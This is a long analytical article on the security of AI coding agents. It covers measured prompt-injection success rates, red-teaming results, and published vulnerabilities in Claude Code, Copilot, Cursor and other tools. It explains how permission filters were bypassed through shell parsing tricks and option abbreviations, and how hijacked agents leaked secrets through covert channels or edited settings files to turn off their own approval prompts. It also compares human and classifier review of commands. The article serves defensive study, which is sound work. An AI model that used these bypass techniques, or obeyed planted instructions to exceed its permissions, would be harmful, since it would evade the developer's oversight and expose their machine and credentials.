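An attacker can also spread the tries over many victims, for example by poisoning documentation that thousands of agents read. The results are then closely related, because a text that fools one agent will probably fool others running the same model on similar tasks. The chance that no agent is hijacked is therefore higher than if the tries were independent, but the expected number of hijacked agents is still k × p, the number of agents times the chance of hijacking each one. At 0.1% per agent, a text that reaches 10,000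 agents would hijack ten on average.

The formula also helps interpret a test in which no attacks succeed. If the true success rate against Fable 5.1 were 0.1%, there would be a 6% chance that all 2,826 independent attempts would fail, so the stronger Shade test can't confidently rule out a rate slightly below 0.1%. For the 720 failed attempts in the Trajectory Labs test, a success rate of about 0.4% would give the same 6% chance.

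### Better models against better attackers

Training has clearly worked against known attacks. An early version of GPT-Red found "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, a form of direct injection whose success rate reached 95% or more against GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports a rate below 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Against Anthropic's models, the original Shade succeeded in 7.03% of its coding attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.56% on Opus 5. Both companies have retired older injection tests because recent models get nearly perfect scores on them.

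Models were already improving in 2025, though from a much worse starting point. An attack called Tree of Attacks with Pruning generates many candidate injections, discards the weak ones and develops the rest. SecurityWeek reports that its success rate in an email scenario fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. SecurityWeek argues that the realistic purpose of such defences is to make attacks harder and more expensive. By that standard, training has succeeded, since someone who copies a published attack from 2025 will now usually fail against a leading model.

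A parameterised query guarantees protection even against SQL injection attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas training offers only a success rate measured on the attacks in a test. The work by Ye and colleagues suggests one reason why new attacks might succeed. If a model judges where text came from partly by its style, training may teach it to distrust the styles of known attacks while attacks in other styles still work. This explanation is plausible, but the system cards include no test of it.

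In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

Later results have followed a similar pattern. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, all 200 injection attempts against Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed. In July, Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, wrote in a post quoted by Willison that Opus 5 was "very hard to prompt inject successfully". In September, Gray Swan's stronger version of Shade succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5, with at least one success in each of the 40 scenarios.

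That last figure partly reflects requests that Opus 4.8 answered, but Anthropic confirms that some attacks succeeded against Opus 5 itself. The fixed benchmark had also become harder. Opus 5's 15-try rate rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, when the results covered nine more scenarios and about 670 more attacks. The July figures were accurate for the attacks available at the time but were a poor guide to the model's performance against new ones.

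Anthropic calls the stronger Shade test "highly permissive" because the attacker trains on the same scenarios it will face and gets 200 tries at each. Real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. These are fair reasons not to treat 90.93% as a forecast. They apply less to coding agents than to a company's private system, because anyone can install a popular coding agent and practise on it unobserved. Only the final, successful attack then has to reach the victim.

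OpenAI has shown that this kind of rehearsal can work. It let GPT-Red test injections on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and watch the agent's tool calls. GPT-Red then used the injections it had developed against the real machine and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

The vendors do not claim to have solved the problem. In Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, an adaptive attacker with 100 tries per environment had a 1.4% success rate against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, yet the company called prompt injection "far from a solved problem". According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

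## Permission filters that decide which commands may run

When a planted instruction gets past the model's training, the model writes a tool call, which the harness can still block. For shell commands, many harnesses rely on a permission filter, a set of fixed rules that determines which commands may run. Because the rules are fixed, the filter treats the same command the same way every time, regardless of the wording in a README. This consistency also helps attackers, who can exploit a gap in the filter on every attempt until the vendor closes it.

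### How a filter judges a command

Most commands a coding agent runs are harmless, such as listing a folder or searching for a word. A filter lets these run at once and asks the user about the rest. *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (RyotaK, 2026), by a security engineer at the Japanese company GMO Flatt Security, describes how Claude Code did this in 2025. Anthropic had classed several programs, including ones for sorting text and showing manual pages, as read-only, meaning that they normally display information without changing anything.

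Filters use allowlists, which name the only things that may run without approval, and blocklists, which name what to stop and let everything else run. Claude Code combined an allowlist of read-only programs with a blocklist of dangerous options for each program (an option is a word or letter in the command that changes what the program does). For example, the sorting program could run without approval unless the command contained an option that Anthropic knew could write a file.

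Developers can add their own rules. The security company Adversa AI explains in *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* that Claude Code accepts deny rules that block a command, allow rules that approve it in advance, and ask rules that always prompt the user. Adversa's example tries to prevent data theft by denying two common download programs, but it allows Git and a package manager. These can also send data over the network, so the example wouldn't achieve its aim. Adversa also found that deny rules could silently fail to apply, because the full security checks used too many tokens.

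All these rules check the text of the command, but the shell changes that text before running it. The shell removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values, and runs any embedded commands to insert their output. It then starts the program, which interprets the resulting words in its own way. The filter protects the user only if it interprets the command the same way the shell and the program do.

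NIST's *CVE-2026-24053 Detail* reports that Claude Code incorrectly parsed a piece of syntax in Zsh, an alternative to the widely used Bash shell, and could therefore write files outside the project folder without asking the user for permission. The flaw affected only Zsh users, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.74.

### An invented program with forty options

Suppose a program called Tidy sorts the lines of a file and has 40 options. Thirty-eight of them affect only how it sorts and displays the lines. Of the other two, "savefile" writes the result to any file the user names, and "launcher" starts another program to help with large jobs. An attacker could use "savefile" to overwrite a file and "launcher" to run other software.

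A blocklist for Tidy needs more than two entries if the two dangerous options can each be spelled in several ways. Suppose that both also have a one-letter form, and that Tidy accepts any abbreviation of a long name down to three letters. Each eight-letter name then has six accepted spellings, so the blocklist has to cover 12 long forms and 2 short ones. Many programs also let users combine one-letter options. If Tidy does too, and 20 of its harmless options have a one-letter form, putting one of those letters in front of a dangerous letter gives 40 more spellings, and putting two different ones in front gives another 760.

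The shell allows more variants because it removes quotation marks. Tidy receives the same word whichever letters of "savefile" are quoted. Each of the eight letters can be quoted or unquoted, so there are 2^8, or 256, ways to write it. A filter can cover many spellings with one pattern, but only if its author has thought of that kind of variation.

The filter also has to identify which of the 40 options take a value, because the word after such an option is its value, while the word after any other option might be the file to sort. If the filter is wrong about even a harmless option, it may skip a word that Tidy will act on. A complete rule therefore needs correct information about all 40 options, and it may become incomplete whenever a new version of Tidy adds another.

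An allowlist could instead name the five options that agents use most, each in one exact spelling, and refer every other command to the user. Its author doesn't need to know about abbreviations or the other 35 options, and new options don't create gaps. If the author leaves out a harmless option, the user just gets an unnecessary question, whereas a dangerous option missing from a blocklist is open to an attacker. The author still has to judge those five options correctly, along with a similar handful for every other program on the list.

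### From blocklist to allowlist in Claude Code

An allowlist can also permit too much. GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) attributes an early Claude Code flaw to "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands". Anthropic had assumed that the listed commands were safe to run without a permission prompt, but together they could read a file and send its contents over the network. The flaw affected versions before 1.0.24. Later versions still had blocklists of options for the programs they allowed.

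RyotaK began investigating those blocklists after Claude Code ran a command without approval, even though its permission checks were on. RyotaK found eight ways past the filter, all tracked as CVE-2025-66032. Any of them could have let an attacker use a planted instruction to run commands on the developer's machine.

The eight flaws match the difficulties with Tidy quite closely. In three cases, the blocklist had missed a dangerous option or feature. In a fourth, the program accepted an abbreviation that the filter didn't recognise. In a fifth, the program could start other programs through its own small editing language, without any special option. In two more, the filter split the command into words differently from the software that ran it. The last flaw was in how the filter handled shell variables, so it wasn't confined to one program's rules.

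Anthropic had assumed that it could list everything dangerous about an otherwise safe program. In version 1.0.93 it switched to an allowlist, which RyotaK recommends for any security-sensitive feature of this kind. With an allowlist, an option that Anthropic has never considered triggers a permission prompt. But the filter must still read the command correctly, or what it approves will differ from what runs.

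Fixes can also give other researchers a place to start. SpecterOps' *An Evening with Claude (Code)* (2025) describes a researcher searching Claude Code's program files, which Anthropic had obfuscated. The researcher soon recognised a filter pattern from someone else's published finding and began testing whether the current version had another flaw. The filter's rules come with the product, so attackers can test ways around them unobserved, as they can with the model.

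By June 2026, RyotaK had reported around 50 separate vulnerabilities that let an attacker bypass Claude Code's permission system and run arbitrary commands. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) doesn't say how many had similar causes, and the total may include the original eight. The total also doesn't show how many gaps remain, and RyotaK calls Anthropic "very responsive" to the reports. Still, 50 reports from one person are strong evidence that the move to an allowlist did not make the filter reliable. RyotaK concluded that the permission model "isn't hardened enough to safely handle untrusted input".

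### Novee's three rounds

*Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes a talk that Elad Meged of the security company Novee gave at the Black Hat security conference in August. Meged found three vulnerabilities in Claude Code in succession, each after Anthropic had patched the one before. Meged attacked Claude Code through instructions planted in a public issue. It was running in Anthropic's own GitHub repository with the default settings, so Anthropic could not blame a customer's configuration.

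The first attack succeeded even though the harness put commands through 23 checks. The filter treated the value of one Git option as harmless text, but Git used it as the location of a program to run. This allowed remote code execution on the machine running the job. Anthropic responded by removing the agent's access to the shell. This was a much stronger fix than adding a twenty-fourth check, because the agent can no longer run a shell command that the filter has misinterpreted. But the agent could still read files.

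The second attack used read commands that ran without approval. Reading can do harm even though it changes nothing, because a secret that the agent has read can go into a later tool call. Meged stole secrets this way. Anthropic patched this flaw as well, but Claude Code could still fetch pages from certain websites without approval.

One of those sites was Hugging Face, where people publish AI models and related files. According to *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, Claude Code's approval covered every address on the site, including files an attacker had uploaded. It applied even when a user had restricted which tools the agent could use. Hugging Face publishes download counts, so an agent could leak a secret through its choice of files to fetch. The advisory that GitLab reproduces calls this a "covert out-of-band channel". Anthropic had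 in effect assumed that fetching a page from a reputable site only brings information in.

Anthropic fixed CVE-2026-54316 in version 2.1.163. INCIBE traces the flaw back to version 0.2.54, so a hijacked agent could have sent data to an attacker the whole time Anthropic was fixing the command filter, even if those fixes had worked perfectly.

Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, notes that Anthropic issued several patches during the disclosure process before it assigned this CVE, so a count of CVEs would capture less of the history than a list of patches. The vulnerability tracker Intruder lists CVE-2026-54316 at 6.0 (medium) under CVSS 4.0 and 9.1 (critical) under CVSS 3.1. The two scores differ in their assumptions as well as their formulas. The 9.1 score is based on an attack that needs no involvement from the victim, and it counts tampering with data as well as theft. The 6.0 score is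 based on an attack that requires certain conditions and some involvement from the victim, and it counts only theft. The lower score fits the advisory better because the advisory describes only theft, though a stolen credential could let an attacker do much more elsewhere.

Meged also found flaws in Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex, and attributes them all to the same mistake. One part of the product marks something as safe, and a later part uses it with more power than the original check accounted for. The Hugging Face approval fits this description because a judgement about a website's reputation became permission to contact any address on it.

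### GuardFall: eleven open-source agents

Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, published in June 2026, suggests that Claude Code's filter is not unusually weak, though it may look that way because it has had more published scrutiny than most. Adversa tested eleven popular open-source agents to see whether a command could look harmless to the agent's filter but become destructive once Bash had processed it. The techniques were decades old. Some relied on the shell's handling of quotation marks, variables and embedded commands. Others disguised a command as data until a second program ran it, or used the destructive options of ordinary programs.

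Adversa's lead researcher, Omer Ben Simon, told SecurityWeek that ten of the eleven agents "leave the gap open in one of four ways". Only five of the ten relied on a filter. Three of these (Hermes, opencode and Goose) compared the command's raw text with a list of patterns, which gave almost no protection. The other two, Cline and Roo-Code, first split the command into words and did much better. Three more agents had no filter and relied on the user to approve commands. The last two ran everything in a container, a disposable environment separate from the rest of the machine, but a documented setting turned the container off and left no filter in its place.

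The table gives the scores Adversa published for individual filters. The set of test cases differed slightly between agents because some techniques did not apply to every filter.

| Agent | How the filter reads a command | Disguised or destructive commands it let through |
|---|---|---|
| opencode | Matches patterns against raw text | 16 of 16 |
| Goose | Matches patterns against raw text | 22 of 23 |
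| Cline, blocklist only | Splits the command into words first | 8 of 13 |
| Cline, allowlist and blocklist | Splits the command into words first | 2 of 13 |
| Roo-Code | Splits the command into words first | 4 of 18 |
| Continue | Follows the shell's own steps more closely | 0 of 21 |

The two rows for Cline are the most useful comparison because only the lists changed. Adding an allowlist cut failures on the same 13 cases from eight to two. The sample is small, and the result would depend on which programs the developer had allowed, but it supports RyotaK's advice. By contrast, Adversa reports that a raw-text filter with 30 patterns failed against these techniques as often as one with three.

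Adversa also ran live attacks on ten of the agents, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These attacks depended on two further conditions. First, the model had to issue the harmful command. It refused when asked directly but complied when the request looked like routine project work. Second, the agent had to be running commands without human approval or with its container off, which Adversa says is common in unattended build pipelines. A developer who reads and approves each command has more protection than the "ten of eleven" headline implies.

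Adversa expects closed-source agents such as Cursor and Claude Code to have similar problems. Claude Code's history makes that plausible, but the GuardFall survey did not cover closed-source agents.

### What better parsing can fix

Continue, the agent that passed Adversa's test, is a coding assistant whose filter works through a command in five steps:

1. It splits the command into words as the shell would, which removes any misleading quotation marks.
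2. If a word contains a variable, it asks the user, because the text alone does not show what the shell will put there.
3. If one command contains another, it judges the inner command too, and never treats the whole more leniently than the inner part.
4. If the command passes its output to a program that would run it as code, it asks the user.
5. It refuses certain destructive commands outright, whatever the user's settings.

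Each of the first four steps handles a family of ways to disguise a command, including unpublished variants. A vendor that adds patterns one at a time has to learn of each variant before it can add a pattern for it. Adversa estimates that an experienced engineer could reproduce the design in two days, which makes it hard to justify matching raw text instead.

But the filter's success depends heavily on having a user there to review commands. In Continue's default mode in the editor, it either blocked each of the 24 commands in Adversa's live test or requested approval. The command-line version has an automatic setting that skips these requests, and with it on, the filter still refused six commands, but the other 18 ran or would have run. For those 18, better parsing only replaced a silent failure with an approval request, so the protection depended on a user being there to answer it.

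The confirmation prompts also interrupt harmless work. They appear when a command uses the usual variable for the user's home folder or creates a folder named after today's date. Adversa found that a developer would have to confirm several harmless commands per session, and acknowledges that this tempts people to turn the prompts off.

Adversa calls Continue's design "sound" but reports two remaining gaps. The filter can miss a command embedded inside a quoted part of another, and it does not recognize every option that makes an ordinary program destructive. A more careful parser could close the first gap. The second is the same problem as with Tidy. A parser can establish that Tidy will receive the word "savefile", but someone still has to specify that "savefile" overwrites files.

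Shortening the allowlist reduces the number of dangerous inputs the filter has to recognise. RyotaK describes an example from the workflows in which Claude Code handles GitHub issues. The program it used to display an issue also accepted a web address, and an attacker could have hidden a secret in that address. Anthropic put a small script in front of the program. The script accepts exactly one issue number and rejects everything else, so it doesn't need to recognise suspicious addresses. This works because displaying an issue is a narrow job. On a developer's own machine, the agent needs many programs with many combinations of options, and a list that strict would lead to constant requests for approval.

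A filter can read a command correctly and still allow a forbidden action, because the command's text doesn't always show what it will do. For example, a command may name a symbolic link, which is a disk entry that points to another file. According to GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, a user could deny Claude Code access to a file and the agent could still read it through a link with a different name, because the filter checked only the name. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.7. The harness had to check the disk, because the command alone couldn't show where the link led.

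The same limit applies to commands that run a project's own code. In one of Adversa's laboratory attacks, the project's build file included a step that deleted cloud credentials whenever someone ran the tests. The agent, Plandex, ran the usual test command, which deleted the credentials. Plandex has no filter, but even a perfect parser would have found only an ordinary test command, because the harmful step was in the build file. The attacker could have written that step in any programming language. A filter could ask the user before every test run, but coding agents run tests often, and the user would have to read the build files to give an informed answer.

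## Editor, plugin and Git features that run code

An attack can also succeed without any suspicious shell command, so even a perfect permission filter would miss it. Code editors, coding agents and Git read settings from files in the project folder. Some of these settings name a program to run or an address to contact, and others control what the agent may do without asking. An agent that can edit these files may be able to run code or lift its own restrictions by changing a line of text.

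Suppose the leap-year project has a settings file for the developer's editor. The file sets the indentation and names a program that tidies the code whenever someone saves a file, so that everyone on the project gets the same formatting. If a planted instruction gets the agent to name a different program there, the harness detects only a small edit to a text file in the folder where the agent is supposed to work. The next time the developer saves, the editor runs the program the attacker chose.

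Editor makers knew before coding agents existed that a downloaded project could contain dangerous settings. Some added workspace trust, which restricts risky features until the developer confirms that they trust the folder. But the developer can only judge the settings the folder contains at that moment, and an agent can change them later.

### The IDEsaster study

Security researcher Ari Marzouk spent six months looking for such weaknesses in AI-assisted editors and published the results in December 2025 under the name IDEsaster. An IDE (integrated development environment) is a code editor with built-in tools for running and testing programs. Every AI editor Marzouk tested was vulnerable. The Hacker News (2025) reported more than 30 vulnerabilities, 24 with CVE identifiers, in products including Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Junie and Cline.

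The attacks had the same three parts:

1. Planted text takes over the model.
2. The model uses a tool that the harness runs without asking the user, such as one that writes a project file.
3. The result triggers a legitimate feature of the editor, which runs a program or sends data out.

In one group of cases, the feature checked the format of data files. An editor can download a description of the correct format from an address given in the file. If a hijacked agent had written a secret into that address, the editor would send the secret out when it fetched the description. Restricting the agent's own web access wouldn't have prevented this, because the editor made the request.

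Marzouk argues that vendors left the editor out of their threat models. Its features had been there for years and seemed safe, and they were much safer when a person decided what went into the files. An attack can succeed even when each part of the chain works as its designers intended.

The second and third parts are ordinary software and work every time, so the whole attack succeeds about as often as the model obeys the planted text. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often such attacks would work against today's models, but much stronger evidence that in late 2025 these products had little besides the model to stop an attack. The number of flaws is harder to interpret because Cursor, Windsurf and several others reuse code from Microsoft's VS Code editor, so one inherited feature can lead to a CVE in each.

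Other researchers kept finding broadly similar flaws. In March 2026, Piotr Ryciak of the security company Mindgard presented 37 vulnerabilities from an audit of more than 15 AI coding tools, according to *37 Vulnerabilities Exposed Across 15 AI IDEs*.

### Copilot's approval setting

The clearest case of an agent changing its own permissions is CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot. Copilot could edit project files without approval, including the editor settings file, where one setting turned off its approval requests. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how a planted instruction could make Copilot change that setting and then run commands without asking, allowing an attacker to take over the developer's machine.

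Microsoft had treated edits inside the project folder as low-risk. This was reasonable for source code, which the developer could review before running, but changes to the settings file took effect as soon as Copilot saved them. Embrace The Red, a security researcher's blog, had described a similar flaw in Amp, another coding agent, a few days earlier. It recommends checking whether each agent can change its own configuration.

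In August 2025, Microsoft released a fix that required the user's approval before the agent changed the settings file. The GCVE record lists Visual Studio 2022 as affected from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12. In November, Marzouk announced a bypass for the fix in a post that Intruder reproduces. The editor also accepted settings from another kind of project file, which the fix had not covered. Microsoft closed that gap with a second fix under a new identifier, CVE-2025-64660.

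### Cursor's list of MCP servers

Cursor lists MCP servers in a configuration file. Each entry can include the command that starts a server, so anyone who can write to the file can choose a program for Cursor to run.

Cursor had partly foreseen this danger. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail*, the agent needed approval to edit an existing dotfile (a file, usually for configuration, whose name starts with a dot) but not to create a new one. If a project had no list of MCP servers yet, a planted instruction could therefore get the agent to create one containing the attacker's command, which Cursor would then run.

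In *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, Abu (2025) reported the flaw for the security company Aim Labs, which called it CurXecute. Cursor's advisory, as quoted by SecurityWeek, treats the injection as a separate flaw that an attacker would have to combine with this one. CurXecute's severity score was 8.6. The fixed version is 1.3 according to Abu and 1.3.9 according to NVD. After the fix, Cursor also requires approval to create the file.

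Three more flaws that year involved the same file. Tenable covers one called MCPoison alongside CurXecute, AI Productivity describes an error in how Cursor compared file names, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64109* (2025) records a flaw in Cursor's command-line version.

| Flaw | The safeguard | Why it failed | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54135 (CurXecute) | Approval before the agent edits the file | Creating the file needed no approval | 1.3.9 |
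| CVE-2025-54136 (MCPoison) | The user's approval of each server | An approved entry could change later without a new request | 1.3 |
| CVE-2025-59944 | A check for protected file names | The check and the disk disagreed about capital letters | 1.7 |
| CVE-2025-64109 | Warnings before a project's server starts | The command-line version gave no warning | 2025.09.17 |

MCPoison and the command-line flaw needed no prompt injection, because the attacker could put the file in a shared repository and wait for someone else to open it. The command-line flaw is perhaps the most telling of the four, because Cursor released a new product that read the same file as the old one but lacked the old one's protection.

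### Flaws that need no prompt injection

Claude Code also had two flaws in which project settings took effect too early. CVE-2025-59536 allowed Claude Code to run code from a project before the developer had accepted its trust prompt. CVE-2026-21852 allowed a project's settings to change the address to which Claude Code sends model requests. Claude Code contacted that address before showing the trust prompt, which could give the developer's API key to an attacker. Anthropic fixed the first flaw in version 1.0.111 and the second in 2.0.65.

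In September 2026, Manifold Security published GitSpawn, a larger group of the same type, with eight flaws in seven agents. When a coding agent starts in a folder, its harness usually runs Git in the background to find out which files have changed. Git has a setting to speed this up, whose value is a command, and it reads that setting from a configuration file inside the repository. Git therefore runs whatever program the file names, with all the developer's privileges.

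GitSpawn exploits a flaw in how the harness trusts a repository. It works before the model has read anything, so it is not a prompt injection. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) quotes the advisory for goose, one of the seven agents, which confirms that the command runs before goose contacts a model. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the command ran before the user had accepted the trust prompt, and in Qwen Code it ran before the user had logged in. Neither a model that never obeyed planted text nor a permission filter would have stopped the attack, because the harness runs Git itself and not in response to a tool call.

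Cloning a repository, the usual way to download one with Git, does not expose the victim to this attack because it does not copy the repository's configuration file. The victim has to receive the project as a folder with its Git data intact, for example in a zip archive or on a shared drive. Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) makes this distinction in its subtitle, "Cloning a Repo Is Safe. Being Handed One Is Not." The requirement rules out most casual downloads from GitHub, but companies often exchange projects as archives.

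When Manifold retested the agents on 1 September, four of the eight flaws still worked. Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build had one each, and the fourth was a second route in Claude Code, through its cloud review feature. Cursor, goose and OpenAI had fixed theirs. paddo (2026) notes in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* that vendors had closed five of Manifold's reports as duplicates. Someone else had therefore often found the problem first, and an attacker could presumably have found it too.

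A different Cursor flaw does work through cloning. When Cursor loads a project, it looks for the Git program in several places, including the project's folder, and can run a fake one it finds there. Mindgard reported the flaw in December 2025 and published the details seven months later. At that point, Cursor had released neither a patch nor an advisory, according to The Hacker News (2026).

### Plugin4Shell

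Plugins extend an agent with skills, tools or MCP servers, and run with the same access to the developer's machine as the agent. Developers install them from marketplaces, catalogues that often point to the plugin author's repository. To stop an author from replacing a reviewed plugin with a malicious one, a marketplace can pin the plugin to a commit hash, a 40-character identifier for one exact version of the code.

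AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, published in September 2026, reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested a plugin's pinned version from Git but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could make the same request return different code. The agent would install that code and still report the version the marketplace had approved.

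This is an attack on the supply chain, the route by which software reaches its users. The model plays no part in it, so it is also not a prompt injection. A marketplace is exposed even if it reviews every plugin carefully. The fix is a comparison after the download, and *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a single line of code. Only the agent's vendor can add it, because the agent does the download.

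The attack, which AIR calls "zero-click", requires the attacker to first control the repository of a plugin that the victim uses. Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, adds that it requires no action from the victim only where automatic updates are on. Gaining control of a repository is plausible, since AIR found in earlier research that takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills had affected 134,000 agents. AIR sells a competing marketplace and has an interest in making the danger sound large, but an entry in OpenAI's own change log about verifying the versions of Git plugins confirms the basic flaw.

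Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) reports which tools had fixes as of 27 September. Claude Code had one from version 2.1.179 and Codex from 0.146.0. Digital Matters found no fix for Copilot. Google was retiring Gemini CLI for most users and did not plan to patch it. The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 list nine changes but not this fix, so a developer relying on them to decide whether to update would have had no reason to hurry.

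### Protecting settings files

Microsoft and Cursor both responded to flaws in their products by making the agent ask for approval before it changes certain files. This is a good fix for those files, and it causes fairly little inconvenience because most of an agent's edits are to source code. But when a developer wants help with configuration, such as connecting a new MCP server, changing the formatting rules or setting up a way to run the tests, the agent now has to stop for approval, possibly several times.

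A list of protected files is weak because it is a blocklist, like the list of Tidy's dangerous options. Editors read settings from more than one place, as Microsoft found with Copilot. Developers also install extensions, any of which can introduce a setting that names a program and that the agent's vendor may never have heard of. The harness also has to recognise a listed file under every name the disk will accept. Cursor's check failed because of capital letters, and symbolic links caused a similar confusion in the GhostApproval flaws. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* covers those flaws.

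An allowlist would be safer here too, but it is harder to write for files than for commands. A rule that let the agent edit source code freely and made it ask about everything else would still leave build files and tests open, and these can carry an attacker's code too. Requiring approval for every test edit would make the agent very tedious to use. A vendor can more easily protect the settings that control the agent itself. If the harness accepted those settings only from a location outside the project that the agent cannot write to, no edit to the project could switch off the approvals. Teams could no longer share such settings through the repository, but that seems a minor loss.

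GitHub added a stricter control for companies in November 2026. Administrators can now require that Copilot's skills, hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session), MCP servers and extensions come only through plugins, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*. Developers must then package their own tools as plugins before adding them. This makes plugins more important to security, so the control depends on how reliably Copilot checks that it has installed the right plugin.

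### Waiting for trust

With workspace trust, an editor doesn't need a complete list of dangerous settings. In 2021, VS Code had a flaw like GitSpawn, and Microsoft fixed it by blocking all Git operations until the developer trusts the folder. That covers every Git setting, including any added later.

According to paddo, Anthropic instead had Claude Code strip dangerous settings each time it calls Git. This lets the agent show the state of the project immediately, but every new feature that uses Git needs the same treatment, which has proved easy to get wrong. In November 2025, version 2.0.34 stopped one background Git call from running before the trust prompt. Manifold found the same startup behaviour in version 2.1.193, from June 2026, and Anthropic patched it in 2.1.196. The cloud review feature, added in version 2.1.111, did not strip one of the settings that could run a command, and that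 route was still open in version 2.1.252. The original route was closed when paddo tested it on version 2.1.259.

OpenAI's records for Codex show the same difficulty. On the day Manifold published, OpenAI released three CVEs, each for a different Git setting that could run a program.

Trust prompts have their own drawbacks. VS Code restricts Copilot's agent features in folders the user has not trusted (Hermes Codex, *CVE-2025-53773*). Developers often want an agent's help most with an unfamiliar project, when they have little basis for deciding whether to trust the code. They also have to trust the whole folder or none of it, so someone who only wants an explanation of the code may have to give the project permission to start programs.

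A trust prompt also doesn't protect against instructions that arrive after the developer accepts it. A developer could reasonably trust a company's own repository, then ask the agent to read a public issue that contains a planted instruction. In the Copilot attack, the folder could have been safe when the developer opened it.

### Asking about each change

Explicit approval covers later changes because the harness prompts the user before the agent makes one. The Stack reports that the GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin tested several models in VS Code in 2025 and could reliably trick even the most resistant, Claude Sonnet 4. Stepankin hoped that better models would eventually need fewer confirmations, but concluded that "for now, we need to carefully monitor the actions performed by the model". The argument for confirming every action is weaker with newer models, but it remains strong for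 changes to settings, which are rare and can have large effects.

Approval protects the user only if it applies to the exact content that will run. MCPoison worked because Cursor kept the user's approval of a server without checking whether the server's entry had changed. Plugin4Shell was a similar failure, in which a marketplace approved one version of a plugin and the agent installed another. The remedy in both cases is to compare the current content with the approved content, and to ask again or stop if they differ. The user then gets a new approval request after every legitimate update to a shared configuration file, which could happen often on an active project.

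The request also has to show the user what they are approving. In May 2026 Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reported that Anthropic had weakened Claude Code's trust prompt in an update. After that, a cloned repository could start its own programs outside the sandbox with a single keypress, or with none in an automated build pipeline. According to fixvibecode, Adversa found that Claude Code's prompt gave less information than those of the other agents it examined. Gemini CLI listed the MCP servers that a project was set to start and let the user refuse them one by one.

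Anthropic declined the report. According to fixvibecode, the company's position was that a user who agrees to trust a folder has consented to the project's entire configuration, so anything that runs afterwards is working as designed. Kwon's *It's not a bug, it's spec* describes a similar dispute over attacks that rewrite the file listing an editor's MCP servers. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft declined to issue CVEs for their own tools because changing that file "requires explicit user permission". Kwon objects that, in practice, installing the editor often counts as giving that permission.

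The vendors have a point, since running a stranger's project has always carried this risk, and no prompt can make a malicious program safe. But a developer who approves a configuration without being told that it will start a program has hardly consented to running that program. The defence also doesn't apply to GitSpawn in Claude Code, where the program ran before the user had agreed to anything.

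## Approval by people and by a second model

A permission prompt can stop a hijacked model if the user reads it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's August 2026 post on the same feature gave a figure of 97%. The company blames approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to requests after approving many of them.

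A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. Most commands a coding agent proposes are harmless, so a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules covered everything run through a programming language such as Python, so they allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. Trębacz and colleagues found a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI with similar rules for Python.

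### The study of 1,053 testers

To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

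The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Claude Code's approval classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so also requiring an ordinary user's approval would have stopped about 5% of those.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed about the same. Fatigue made people worse, but it can't fully explain their low block rate, since even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. Many may not have understood what they were approving, or may not have cared much about a machine that wasn't theirs.

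That is the study's main limit. A developer with real credentials and a production database at stake might read more carefully, although the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful too. The comparison may also make the classifier look better than it is. A dangerous command swapped in at random probably has little to do with the user's request, and the classifier's job is to compare the two. A competent attacker tries to make the command look like part of the task. The post also doesn't compare how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier blocked in the study.

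Still, these objections don't easily account for a gap this large, at least for a typical user. Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for confirmation, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run.

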